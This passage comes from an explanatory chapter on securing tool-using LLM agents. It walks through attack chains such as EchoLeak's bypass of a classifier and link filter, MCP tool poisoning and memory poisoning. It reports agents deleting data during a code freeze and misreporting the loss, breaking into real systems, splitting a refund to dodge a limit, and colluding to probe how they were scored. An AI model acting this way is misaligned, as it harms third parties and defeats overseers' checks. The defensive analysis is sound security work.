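| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

No model refused often, and the one that refused most, o4-mini, also completed the most tasks. Chua concludes that the models have serious weaknesses and that innocent-sounding prompts substantially weaken their defences.

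The results only partly support this. Chua kept the tasks within the normal limits of a code interpreter, typically 1 to 2 GB of memory. In one example, a model reported the dimensions of the largest table of numbers that would fit in just under 2 GB. Completing a task within these limits shows that the model will run demanding code, but it doesn't show that the code overloaded a server. Google stops code after 30 seconds, so many timeouts may even show that a defence worked.

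The comparison between direct and indirect prompts is also weak because the two groups contain different tasks, so a difference in results could come from the tasks rather than the wording. o4-mini refused 7.4% of the indirect prompts and almost none of the direct ones, the opposite of what Chua's conclusion would suggest. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious prompts, also notes that CIRCLE has a single author and reports no check on how consistently judges would classify the outcomes.

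CIRCLE shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a model's refusals to protect a server. Creating a million small tables could be an attack or a legitimate test of a computer, and the model often can't distinguish the two. A limit on memory or time applies either way. OpenAI gives a Code Interpreter container 1 GB of memory unless the developer pays for more, and Anthropic stops some kinds of code after 90 seconds. The shop would also need a limit on all its sandboxes together. If each one may use 1 GB, 20 simultaneous conversations can exhaust a 16 GB machine without any of them exceeding its own limit.

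*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers a wider range of harm. It tested six models in two code-interpreter programs and checked what the code actually did, such as copying out a file or starting too many processes. Attacks succeeded 48.4% of the time when they contained ready-made code, 55.6% when they gave instructions in ordinary language, and 62.5% when they described in words what the code should do. A filter that looks for dangerous code would miss most of the attacks that worked best.

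However, some of CIBER's attacks assume a great deal of access. In one type of test, the researchers replaced the model's code with harmful code just before an interpreter ran it automatically. Success in that test shows that the interpreter ran the code it received, not that anyone fooled the model. Ba and colleagues also gave the agents real system privileges inside a container, so that harmful actions could take full effect. The same code would do much less damage in a sandbox with no customer files, passwords or network access.

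## Combinations of tools, third-party connectors and stored memory

A sandbox without network access stops the shop's run_code tool from sending data anywhere, but it has no effect on send_email. If a lookup returns a customer's address, the model can copy it into an email two steps later. Neither tool is faulty, because the lookup returns a record that the customer is allowed to see, and the mail server delivers a message that the shop's account is allowed to send.

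Tools are connected through the context, because the model produces each tool call from the whole history $H_n$. Any earlier result can therefore affect any later argument, even if no programmer linked the two tools. Four tools have 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs in which one tool's result can shape another tool's argument, and ten tools have 90. An eleventh tool adds 20 pairs, which a developer doesn't check by testing the new tool on its own.

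### Three capabilities and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the combination that lets an outsider steal data. The agent has

- access to private data,
- exposure to text or images that an outsider could have written, and
- a way to send data out.

An agent that can read outside content, access private data and send data out can follow an injected instruction to pass the private data to an attacker. Security researchers call this exfiltration. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these three abilities.

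Developers easily overlook some of the ways to send data out, such as web requests, images and links. Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send the data out. But people who combine tools from several suppliers have no single vendor to do this for them.

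Willison also wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three capabilities. That is less true of the best models in 2026, some of which resist more than 99% of single attempts in tests with stored attacks. But the combination of capabilities still determines how much an attacker gains when an attempt succeeds.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

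- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. A new session starts with a fresh context. Meta's main example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or restrict whom it can write to without approval. An agent may also change which properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its outside connection before it opens any internal system.

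### Testing the shop's chatbot

Suppose the shop has repaired look_up_order so that it returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and has added product reviews to the document index.

| Part of the chatbot | Outside text | Private data | Sends data out or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_documents, policies and manuals only | No | No | No |
| search_documents, with reviews | Yes | No | No |
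| look_up_order | No | Yes | No |
| run_code, in an empty sandbox with no network | No | No | No |
| send_email, to any address | No | No | Yes |
| The reply on the customer's screen | No | No | Yes, if it can contain images or links |

No row has more than one "yes", but the chatbot as a whole has all three. A reviewer could plant an instruction in a review of a frying pan, and the chatbot could then email the reviewer the home address of the next customer who asks about the pan and their own order.

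The shop could leave out the reviews. Or it could keep them and have the host program always fill in the recipient from the customer's account, so that send_email can't reach a stranger. Data could then get out only through the reply, and the shop could prevent that by displaying answers as plain text.

The count also depends on who the attacker is, so a developer has to count separately for each kind of person who can put text into the context. A customer who types a malicious request can now reach only their own orders, so they have nothing to steal. Before the repair, the same customer could have read everyone's orders, and the reply would have delivered the data without any email or review.

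Both tests can miss deletion. Suppose a simpler version of the chatbot has only the reviews and a new cancel_order tool. A planted review could make it cancel the order of anyone who asks about the pan. No data leaves the shop, so the chatbot passes Willison's test. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that his earlier test covers only data theft and welcomes the fact that Meta's also covers changes.

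But this chatbot might pass the Rule of Two too. It reads outside text and can change something, so it has two of the three properties, which is within the limit. It has the third only if the developer classes the order database as a sensitive system. On Hacker News, Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected that Meta's diagram labelled this pair "safe", although a chatbot with both properties can do harm without any private data. Meta's researchers agreed and changed the label.

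Some harms need only one property or none. A planted review can make the chatbot give a false answer about the pan, and an endless loop in run_code can occupy a server. Meta says the rule supplements ordinary security principles and doesn't cover false statements, an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule helps find dangerous combinations, but a design that passes it may still be unsafe.

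### EchoLeak: theft through an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their email, files and chat messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if they never opened the email or clicked on anything.

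Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's protections:

1. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for prompt injections. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let the email through.
2. Copilot had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long and repeated the instructions under headings on many common office topics, such as staff leave. Questions on any of those topics could then bring up part of the email.
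3. The instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address in its answer.
4. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites. But its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link, and the researchers used another form, which gives the address separately, like a footnote.
5. A link would have required a click, so the researchers used an image instead. Browsers load images automatically.
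6. The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, so it passed the request, with the stolen data, to the researchers' server.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

Copilot had all three of Willison's capabilities, even without a tool for sending email. The mailbox supplied both the outside text and some of the private data, and the browser provided a way to send data out. A developer who had checked only the list of tools would have missed this combination.

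Two of the failed protections were ordinary software rules, not judgements by a model. The link filter failed because its developers overlooked one way of writing a link, much as the command filters missed a rewritten shell command. The list of approved sites failed because one site on it would contact any other site. Rules outside the model are more predictable than the model's refusals, but they still have to cover every route an attacker could use.

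Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from an AI system in commercial use. Willison's list includes earlier demonstrations, but Ravia argues that those required the user to direct the chatbot to malicious content or severely limited what an attacker could take.

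There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real customer. Ravia gives no success rate, so the account shows that the whole chain could work but not how reliably. Aim sells protection against this kind of attack.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

The shop's programmers wrote all four of its tools. Suppose its courier offers a connector, a program that gives chatbots a ready-made track_parcel tool. The shop can install it in minutes, but the courier writes the code and the description that the model reads.

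Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says that each new data source used to need its own custom connector, which made connected systems hard to scale. If ten chatbots each need to reach 200 services, developers have to write 2,000 connectors. With a shared standard, they write one piece of software for each chatbot and each service, or 210 in all. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

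The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread quickly. A year later, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public connectors (called "servers" in MCP). By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many tool calls through MCP as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

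When the shop's host program connects to the courier's server, it requests a list of tools and puts each tool's name, description and schema into the context. If the model calls track_parcel, the host program forwards the call to the server and adds the result to the context. The context therefore contains the courier's tool descriptions from the start, even when a customer asks only about a broken mug, and each call adds more of the courier's text.

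The Model Context Protocol's official specification requires host programs to distrust "annotations", a server's claims about how its tools behave, unless they trust the server. A host program can ignore those claims when it decides whether to run a call, but it can't simply hide a tool's description from the model, which needs it to determine what the tool is for. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

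MCP also makes it easy to build the combination that Willison warns about. One connector may read private files, another may fetch web pages, and a third may send messages. Sometimes a single connector does all three kinds of work. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

### A poisoned description in a WhatsApp demonstration

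Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. A week later, the company demonstrated such an attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

The researchers connected an agent program, Cursor, to two servers. One was trustworthy and could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user first approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions about WhatsApp. Cursor didn't alert the user to the change.

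According to the new description, the agent should send every WhatsApp message to a different number and include the user's recent chats. The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, it followed these instructions and sent the chats to the researchers.

The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and that tool's server only supplied text. The trusted WhatsApp server sent the data, using the access the user had given it. Putting the fact-of-the-day server in a sandbox would therefore have made no difference.

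Cursor displayed a box asking the user to approve the message, but it showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a name, and the message looked like a short greeting. The stolen chats were far to the right on the same line, so the user would have to scroll to see them. Under Meta's rule, human approval counts as supervision, but approval protects the user only if the box shows everything the tool will do.

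In a second experiment, the researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection, without using a malicious server. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and later leaked the user's contacts. This attack was harder than the first. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. It reports no success rates for either experiment, and it sells software that guards against such attacks.

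Poisoned descriptions can lose their effect during a long task. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious tool disguised as a translator. Its description included an instruction to call it whenever corrupted text appeared. The researchers gave agents a 20-round task, inserted corrupted text in one round, and repeated the test 20 times for each position. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the instruction from the start. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it in early rounds, but the rate soon fell almost to zero.

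The description was still in the models' context, but they seemed to stop connecting it with the corrupted text. When Zhou and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a few words about that text, even the small model called the malicious tool at least about 90% of the time in every round. They then used a search program to find trigger text that made models produce such words themselves, and they report that this attack kept working across rounds. A long conversation therefore gives some protection against a crude poisoned description, but not against an attacker who optimises the text.

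### Connectors that change after approval

The shop could read the courier's description before installing the connector, but the WhatsApp demonstration shows why one reading isn't enough. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often published connectors change, using all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one version.

Of those 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed the description, software packages or web address they advertised. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. About 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name. The protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed a server of such a move.

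Most of these changes may be routine. A developer who improves a description or changes hosting companies would be counted too, and Kraishan didn't look for proof of malice. The study also examined only each server's overall description, because the registry doesn't record the descriptions of individual tools. The study therefore can't show how often someone has done what Invariant Labs did.

Kraishan's scanner extracted 69,027 tool declarations from source code and looked for eight kinds of weakness, including descriptions poisoned with hidden instructions. The sample for hand-checking contained 42 findings of each of the other seven kinds but no poisoned descriptions, which suggests that the scanner found few or none. Obvious poisoning therefore seems to be rare in published code. Such a scan could still miss a server that changes its description later, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

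A host program can catch these changes without judging whether they are malicious. It can save the exact description that the user approved, compare it with the current one at each start, and ask for approval again if they differ. If harmless changes are frequent, users would get many of these requests and may start to approve them without reading.

### A flaw in the connector's own code

A connector can also be dangerous when its author is honest. The aws-mcp-server connector lets an assistant run command-line instructions for Amazon's cloud services. Versions before 1.3.0 had a command injection flaw, according to GCVE (2025), although ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2025-5277* quotes the project's own description of a "safe containerized environment". If an assistant read text that an attacker had prepared, the attacker could run any command on the host system, not just the Amazon commands the tool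 was for.

Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk found the flaw, which had a severity of 9.6. The record listed no known attacks when it was published in May 2025. The tool's description stated its purpose accurately, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. Unlike a poisoned description, this flaw can be fixed permanently by installing version 1.3.0 or later.

Researchers have found many other weak connectors. Kraishan's scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.1% of the 14,353 servers whose code it could read, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. Most of these servers accepted network connections without a login. Kraishan's rate is much higher than the one Sun and colleagues found, mainly because they counted only flaws they had triggered in live tests, while Kraishan counted patterns in code without running it. A project's popularity on GitHub was a poor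 guide to its safety.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including SQL injection and requests to internal cloud services. It also found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and grant limited access. Some of those servers may offer only public information or use another kind of login, so the percentage overstates how many are open to abuse. More worrying, the wider group of 640 confirmed servers included 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls.

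### Memory carries text into later sessions

When a chatbot "remembers" a user from an earlier session, the host program has saved notes during that session and added them to the context of the new one. If $I$ is the standing instructions, $M$ the saved notes and $u$ the user's new message, the later session begins with

$$H_0 = I + M + u.$$

Suppose the shop manager's assistant reads an email that appears to come from a supplier. Hidden text in the email leads the assistant to save a note giving a new bank account number for the supplier. The manager deletes the email. Three weeks later, the manager asks the assistant to prepare the month's payments, and it uses the account number from its note.

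The assistant reads no hostile email in the second session, so a detector that checks incoming messages finds nothing. The false note may also look more trustworthy than the email did, because it is now among the assistant's own records. The host program can store each note's source alongside it, so that notes based on emails remain identifiable. The payment software can also refuse any account that a person hasn't confirmed.

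Memory also creates a gap in the Rule of Two, which counts properties within one session. An attack can use all three properties across two sessions that have only two each. The first session needs only outside text and permission to save a note. The second has private data and can prepare payments, and it appears to read nothing from outside, although it reads the saved note. A developer can close the gap by treating any note from a session that read outside text as untrustworthy input.

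An attacker may not need the model to save a false memory. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an untested attack in which a malicious website makes a user's logged-in browser send a forged request to the service that stores the assistant's memories. The request adds a false entry, which the model later retrieves.

An attack through a stored note can also have many more chances to succeed than one through an email that the assistant reads once, because the model may read the note in every later session.

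### Guidance files and error messages

Coding agents have a more visible kind of memory. Many projects contain a guidance file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where people write standing instructions for building and testing the software. The host program loads the file when a session starts, so anyone who can change it can influence every later session.

Agents also fetch guidance from the web. Willison found that Claude Code instructs its model to download documentation from Anthropic's website when a user asks about Claude Code. This is reasonable as long as Anthropic controls the page. If an agent does the same with another company's website, that company, or anyone who breaks into the site, can write part of the agent's instructions.

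Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, measured how much the location of a hostile instruction matters. They studied software projects in which different people control different parts. For example, one developer runs a server, and another developer's coding agent writes the web page that uses it. The first developer cannot access the second one's computer but controls the error messages the server returns.

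The researchers gave agents exactly the same hostile text in three places. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Where the agent encountered the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document prepared in advance | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running software | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

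Malicious instructions in an error message are effective because the agent needs the message to continue its task. If a server reports that a setting is missing, the agent is supposed to work out a repair and try it, so a malicious repair looks like part of the task. A connector's owner could attack an agent the same way, because the owner decides what the connector's error messages contain.

Agents treat a debugging document as information but load a guidance file as instructions to follow, so the low figures for the document don't show that guidance files are safe.

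In the main experiment, ten attacks on five models succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. Success rates were lower against complete commercial products, at 61.3% for OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code. Both products resisted many requests that contained an obviously dangerous command, but several of those attacks worked again when the researchers described the action as ordinary debugging. The researchers ran the tests on a small application they had built and assumed that the attacker already controlled part of it, so the rates don't apply to an outsider without that control.

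Fu and colleagues also showed that a successful attack can outlast its session. A compromised agent copied the hostile text into one of the project's files, and a new agent with an empty context later read the file and followed it. The second agent had no contact with the attacker's server, so disconnecting that server would not have been enough. Someone would also have had to find and clean the file.

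General warnings in the agents' instructions gave little protection. Explicit bans on particular operations stopped many more attacks, but also made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work. An instruction to change a file's permissions may be a correct repair or an attack, and the wording alone often doesn't show which. The host program can identify which server sent the message and use that to limit what the agent may do in response.

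## Damage without an attacker

The attacks described so far began with someone who wanted to misuse the chatbot, but a model can also mistakenly produce a harmful call from text written in good faith, using access that its user is entitled to. The host program runs that call just as it would run a malicious one.

### A refund described and a refund sent

Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool, issue_refund, which pays money straight to a customer's card. The customer with one broken mug out of four should get £13.70. If the model misreads the message and treats all four mugs as broken, it calculates a refund of 4 × £12.50 + £4.80 = £54.80.

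Without the new tool, the chatbot only tells the customer the wrong amount. The member of staff who sends the money can still correct it, though the customer may be annoyed later. With the tool, the shop has overpaid by £41.10 before anyone reads the conversation.

If this happens twice a day, the shop loses £82.20 a day until somebody notices. That comes to about £658 after eight days, the time OpenAI took to detect one of the 2026 incidents described below, and £5,918 after 72 days, the time Anthropic took to discover another.

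### Three causes

The model refunded the wrong amount only because it had the wrong count of broken mugs.

A model can also have the facts right but interpret an instruction too broadly. Suppose the manager asks an assistant to cancel duplicate orders, meaning the ones that a website fault created last night. The assistant cancels every repeated order, including those of a customer who bought the same frying pan twice, as gifts for two people.

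A model may also bypass a restriction to complete its task. Suppose issue_refund rejects any payment above £50, and a customer whose four mugs all broke is owed £54.80. The model could pass the case to a member of staff, or it could send two refunds of £27.40. The customer gets the right amount either way, but the shop set the limit so that a person would check large refunds, and splitting the payment avoids that check.

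Better records help when a model is wrong about the facts, and clearer requests help when it interprets instructions too broadly. Neither does much to prevent the split refund, because the model already had accurate information about what the customer was owed and that the tool had rejected the payment.

Real incidents often have more than one of these causes, and the model's own explanation may be inaccurate. A better test is to correct the supposed mistake, run the model again and see whether it still takes the action.

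### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

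According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then told him that the data could not be recovered. This was also wrong, and Replit's rollback feature restored the data. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started over, its second error would have made the loss permanent.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had seen empty query results and panicked. This suggests that it had a wrong belief about the database, but the same model generated the explanation, which may not be accurate. The agent also violated an explicit restriction, which existed only as text in its context, like the written bans on the job board. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

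### When a wrong belief is only part of the explanation

Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model could attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

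In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a "false belief" that everything the models could reach was part of the exercise (quoted in Willison, 2026). In September, it revised this explanation after restarting the models from partway through the incidents with the evidence in their contexts changed.

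The belief did seem to matter for Opus 4.7. In its reasoning, it identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Mythos 5 behaved differently. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, but stronger evidence that the internet was real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result on its own were also much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless about possible harm. On this evidence, the stated belief was at least partly an excuse for pursuing the task.

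The same reasoning can mislead a monitor, a program that looks for misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the harm as simulated.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this as one example of models submitting sensitive forms they shouldn't have.

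Haiku's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model reached a page with a police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

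Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, it read its instructions too broadly. A person with the same job would probably have known not to practice on a murder inquiry, even though the list of prohibited actions didn't mention it.

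The tip did little damage because it went to the police department's spam folder and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Police can easily disregard a false tip once they know that a machine invented it, but they had no way of knowing that for 81 days.

### Working around a restriction

Anthropic attributes most of the other actions in its October report to "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle when it should stop. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it, so it exploited a flaw and ran commands on the university's server. During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

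The tasks were ordinary, and nobody had asked for a break-in. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, although some involved websites run by American government agencies. To the company's knowledge, none involved customer data.

A much larger case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, which Tom's Hardware describes as roughly 900 tests of whether a model can turn a known software bug into a working attack. Some of the tests were accidentally impossible. Agents working on them looked for ways to cheat, and hundreds broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

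OpenAI had given each agent an isolated environment with tools for running code and installing software packages. The agents all used the same internal package service, through which they found one another and set up a message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

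The agents quickly worked out how to generate the answers the tests required. But they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. According to METR, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were worried about.

That belief doesn't fully explain the attack, because agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. An unreleased model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", carried out most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%.

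OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials, some internal data, and administrator access to one group of connected machines. The incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before this happened. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It took that copy of the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

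The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

METR's account of the agents' motives has some limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though METR says these AI readers are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions.

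### Access, reversibility and speed

The models' behaviour started these incidents, but they could damage only what they had access to, and how soon someone noticed affected what could still be repaired.

| Incident | Access that made it possible | What could be undone | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Permission to change live data | The deletion, using a stored copy | Short, as the owner was using the project |
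| Opus 4.7 attacks a company | An internet connection open by mistake | The deletions, if the company had copies, but not the theft of data | Unknown; Anthropic found it in a later review |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | Forms on live websites | The tip, once the police knew it was false | 72 days |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | A shared service with a route to the internet | The stolen passwords, by replacing them, but not the copying of code | 8 days from the first compromise |

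An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with reasonable effort. This depends on the system as well as the action. Deleting a table is reversible if a recent copy exists, but nobody can reliably take back a sent email or a stolen file.

The chance to undo an action can also expire. Suppose the shop copies its database every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. If an agent deletes the orders table and the staff notice the next morning, they lose at most a day's orders. But if an agent changes some delivery addresses and nobody notices for 72 days, the shop will have deleted every copy made before the change.

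Speed made the Hugging Face intrusion worse. According to Greenblatt, hundreds of agents were using a method of obtaining data from the company's servers within hours of one agent finding it. The intrusion ended six days before OpenAI detected it, so stopping the agents on 19 July couldn't have prevented the damage. Stopping the earlier run on 27 June and investigating the message board might have prevented it.

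The false tip was a single message, so speed had little to do with the damage it caused. In the Replit case, the agent's access to the live database mattered most, and speed mattered less because one command was enough to do the damage.

The model's behavior is still part of the cause of each incident. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The setup was similar for all three, so the difference comes mostly from how the models behave.

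But Anthropic also believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent internal tests that used the company's sandbox software found no case in which a model broke out to reach outside resources. Some models exploited configuration mistakes but did not compromise anything outside the sandbox.

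### How rare are these incidents?

The rate depends mostly on which runs go into the total.

| Runs in the total | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's widest search, about 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Cybersecurity tests where Claude might have reached the internet, about 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| British government tests of Mythos 5 with internet access, 43 | 9 | 21% |
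| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 | Number not given | about 80% |

The British figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and covers any action beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organisations. The two searches counted only serious break-ins. The widest search also included many runs in which the model had no internet connection, so it couldn't attack anyone. Searches can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did with a January 2026 break-in that the company didn't find until August.

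None of these figures shows what happens in ordinary use. In cybersecurity tests, testers switch off safeguards that customers' versions have and tell the model to attack something. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity behind the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe.

Some monitoring data comes closer to ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. At the same rates, the shop's chatbot would circumvent restrictions fewer than ten times in 20,000 conversations of five outputs each. Most of these cases would probably be trivial, but we can't tell from the rate how many would resemble the split refund or the intrusion at the university.

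No one knows how often coding agents delete live data. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to record them systematically. Even a full list of incidents would not give a rate without the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

People make the same kinds of mistakes. In February 2017, an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and disabled much of the company's storage service in one region for several hours. A month earlier, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database while trying to repair a copy of it. Nobody knows how often people make such mistakes either, so it is unknown whether an agent with the same access would delete a database more often than an engineer would.

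Unlike human engineers, copies of a model can share a weakness and act on it at the same time, as the agents at OpenAI did. Another difference is that an engineer may realise the mistake at once. The engineer at GitLab stopped the command after a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained. Several of the company's backup methods were not working, and it permanently lost about six hours of data.

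## Designs that limit what a model's output can trigger

If the shop's chatbot tries to refund £54.80 for one broken mug, the host program can block the refund without determining whether a hostile review or a misreading caused the mistake. This works only if ordinary code makes the check, because the model may not follow a written instruction.

### Checks in code or a better model?

David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the chatbot's tools, and to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same tool call. This code keeps working when the shop switches models or an attacker finds new wording.

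Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that catching 99% of injections is useless in security, because attackers look for the other 1%. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They point to image recognition, where researchers have tried for more than a decade to build models that altered pictures can't fool.

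Even so, most work on agent safety tries to improve the model or the way developers use it, according to Summers and colleagues. There are good reasons for this. A well-trained model's resistance applies to every task, while someone has to write and maintain the rules for each tool. Training also lets the model keep all its tools. And it can help where a permission check can't, such as when the model is about to make a permitted payment for the wrong amount.

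Training already helps models resist many planted instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that five models with no added defence resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks in three tests that planted instructions in web pages and other tool results. When the instructions were in tool descriptions or in skill files, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, the same models resisted an average of only 57% to 76% of attacks, depending on the test.

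A developer can use both training to make harmful calls rarer and checks in code to reduce the damage from the ones that remain. If a bad refund can cost the shop at most £50, the shop can accept a failure rate that would be intolerable in a chatbot with access to its bank account.

### Narrow tools with checked arguments

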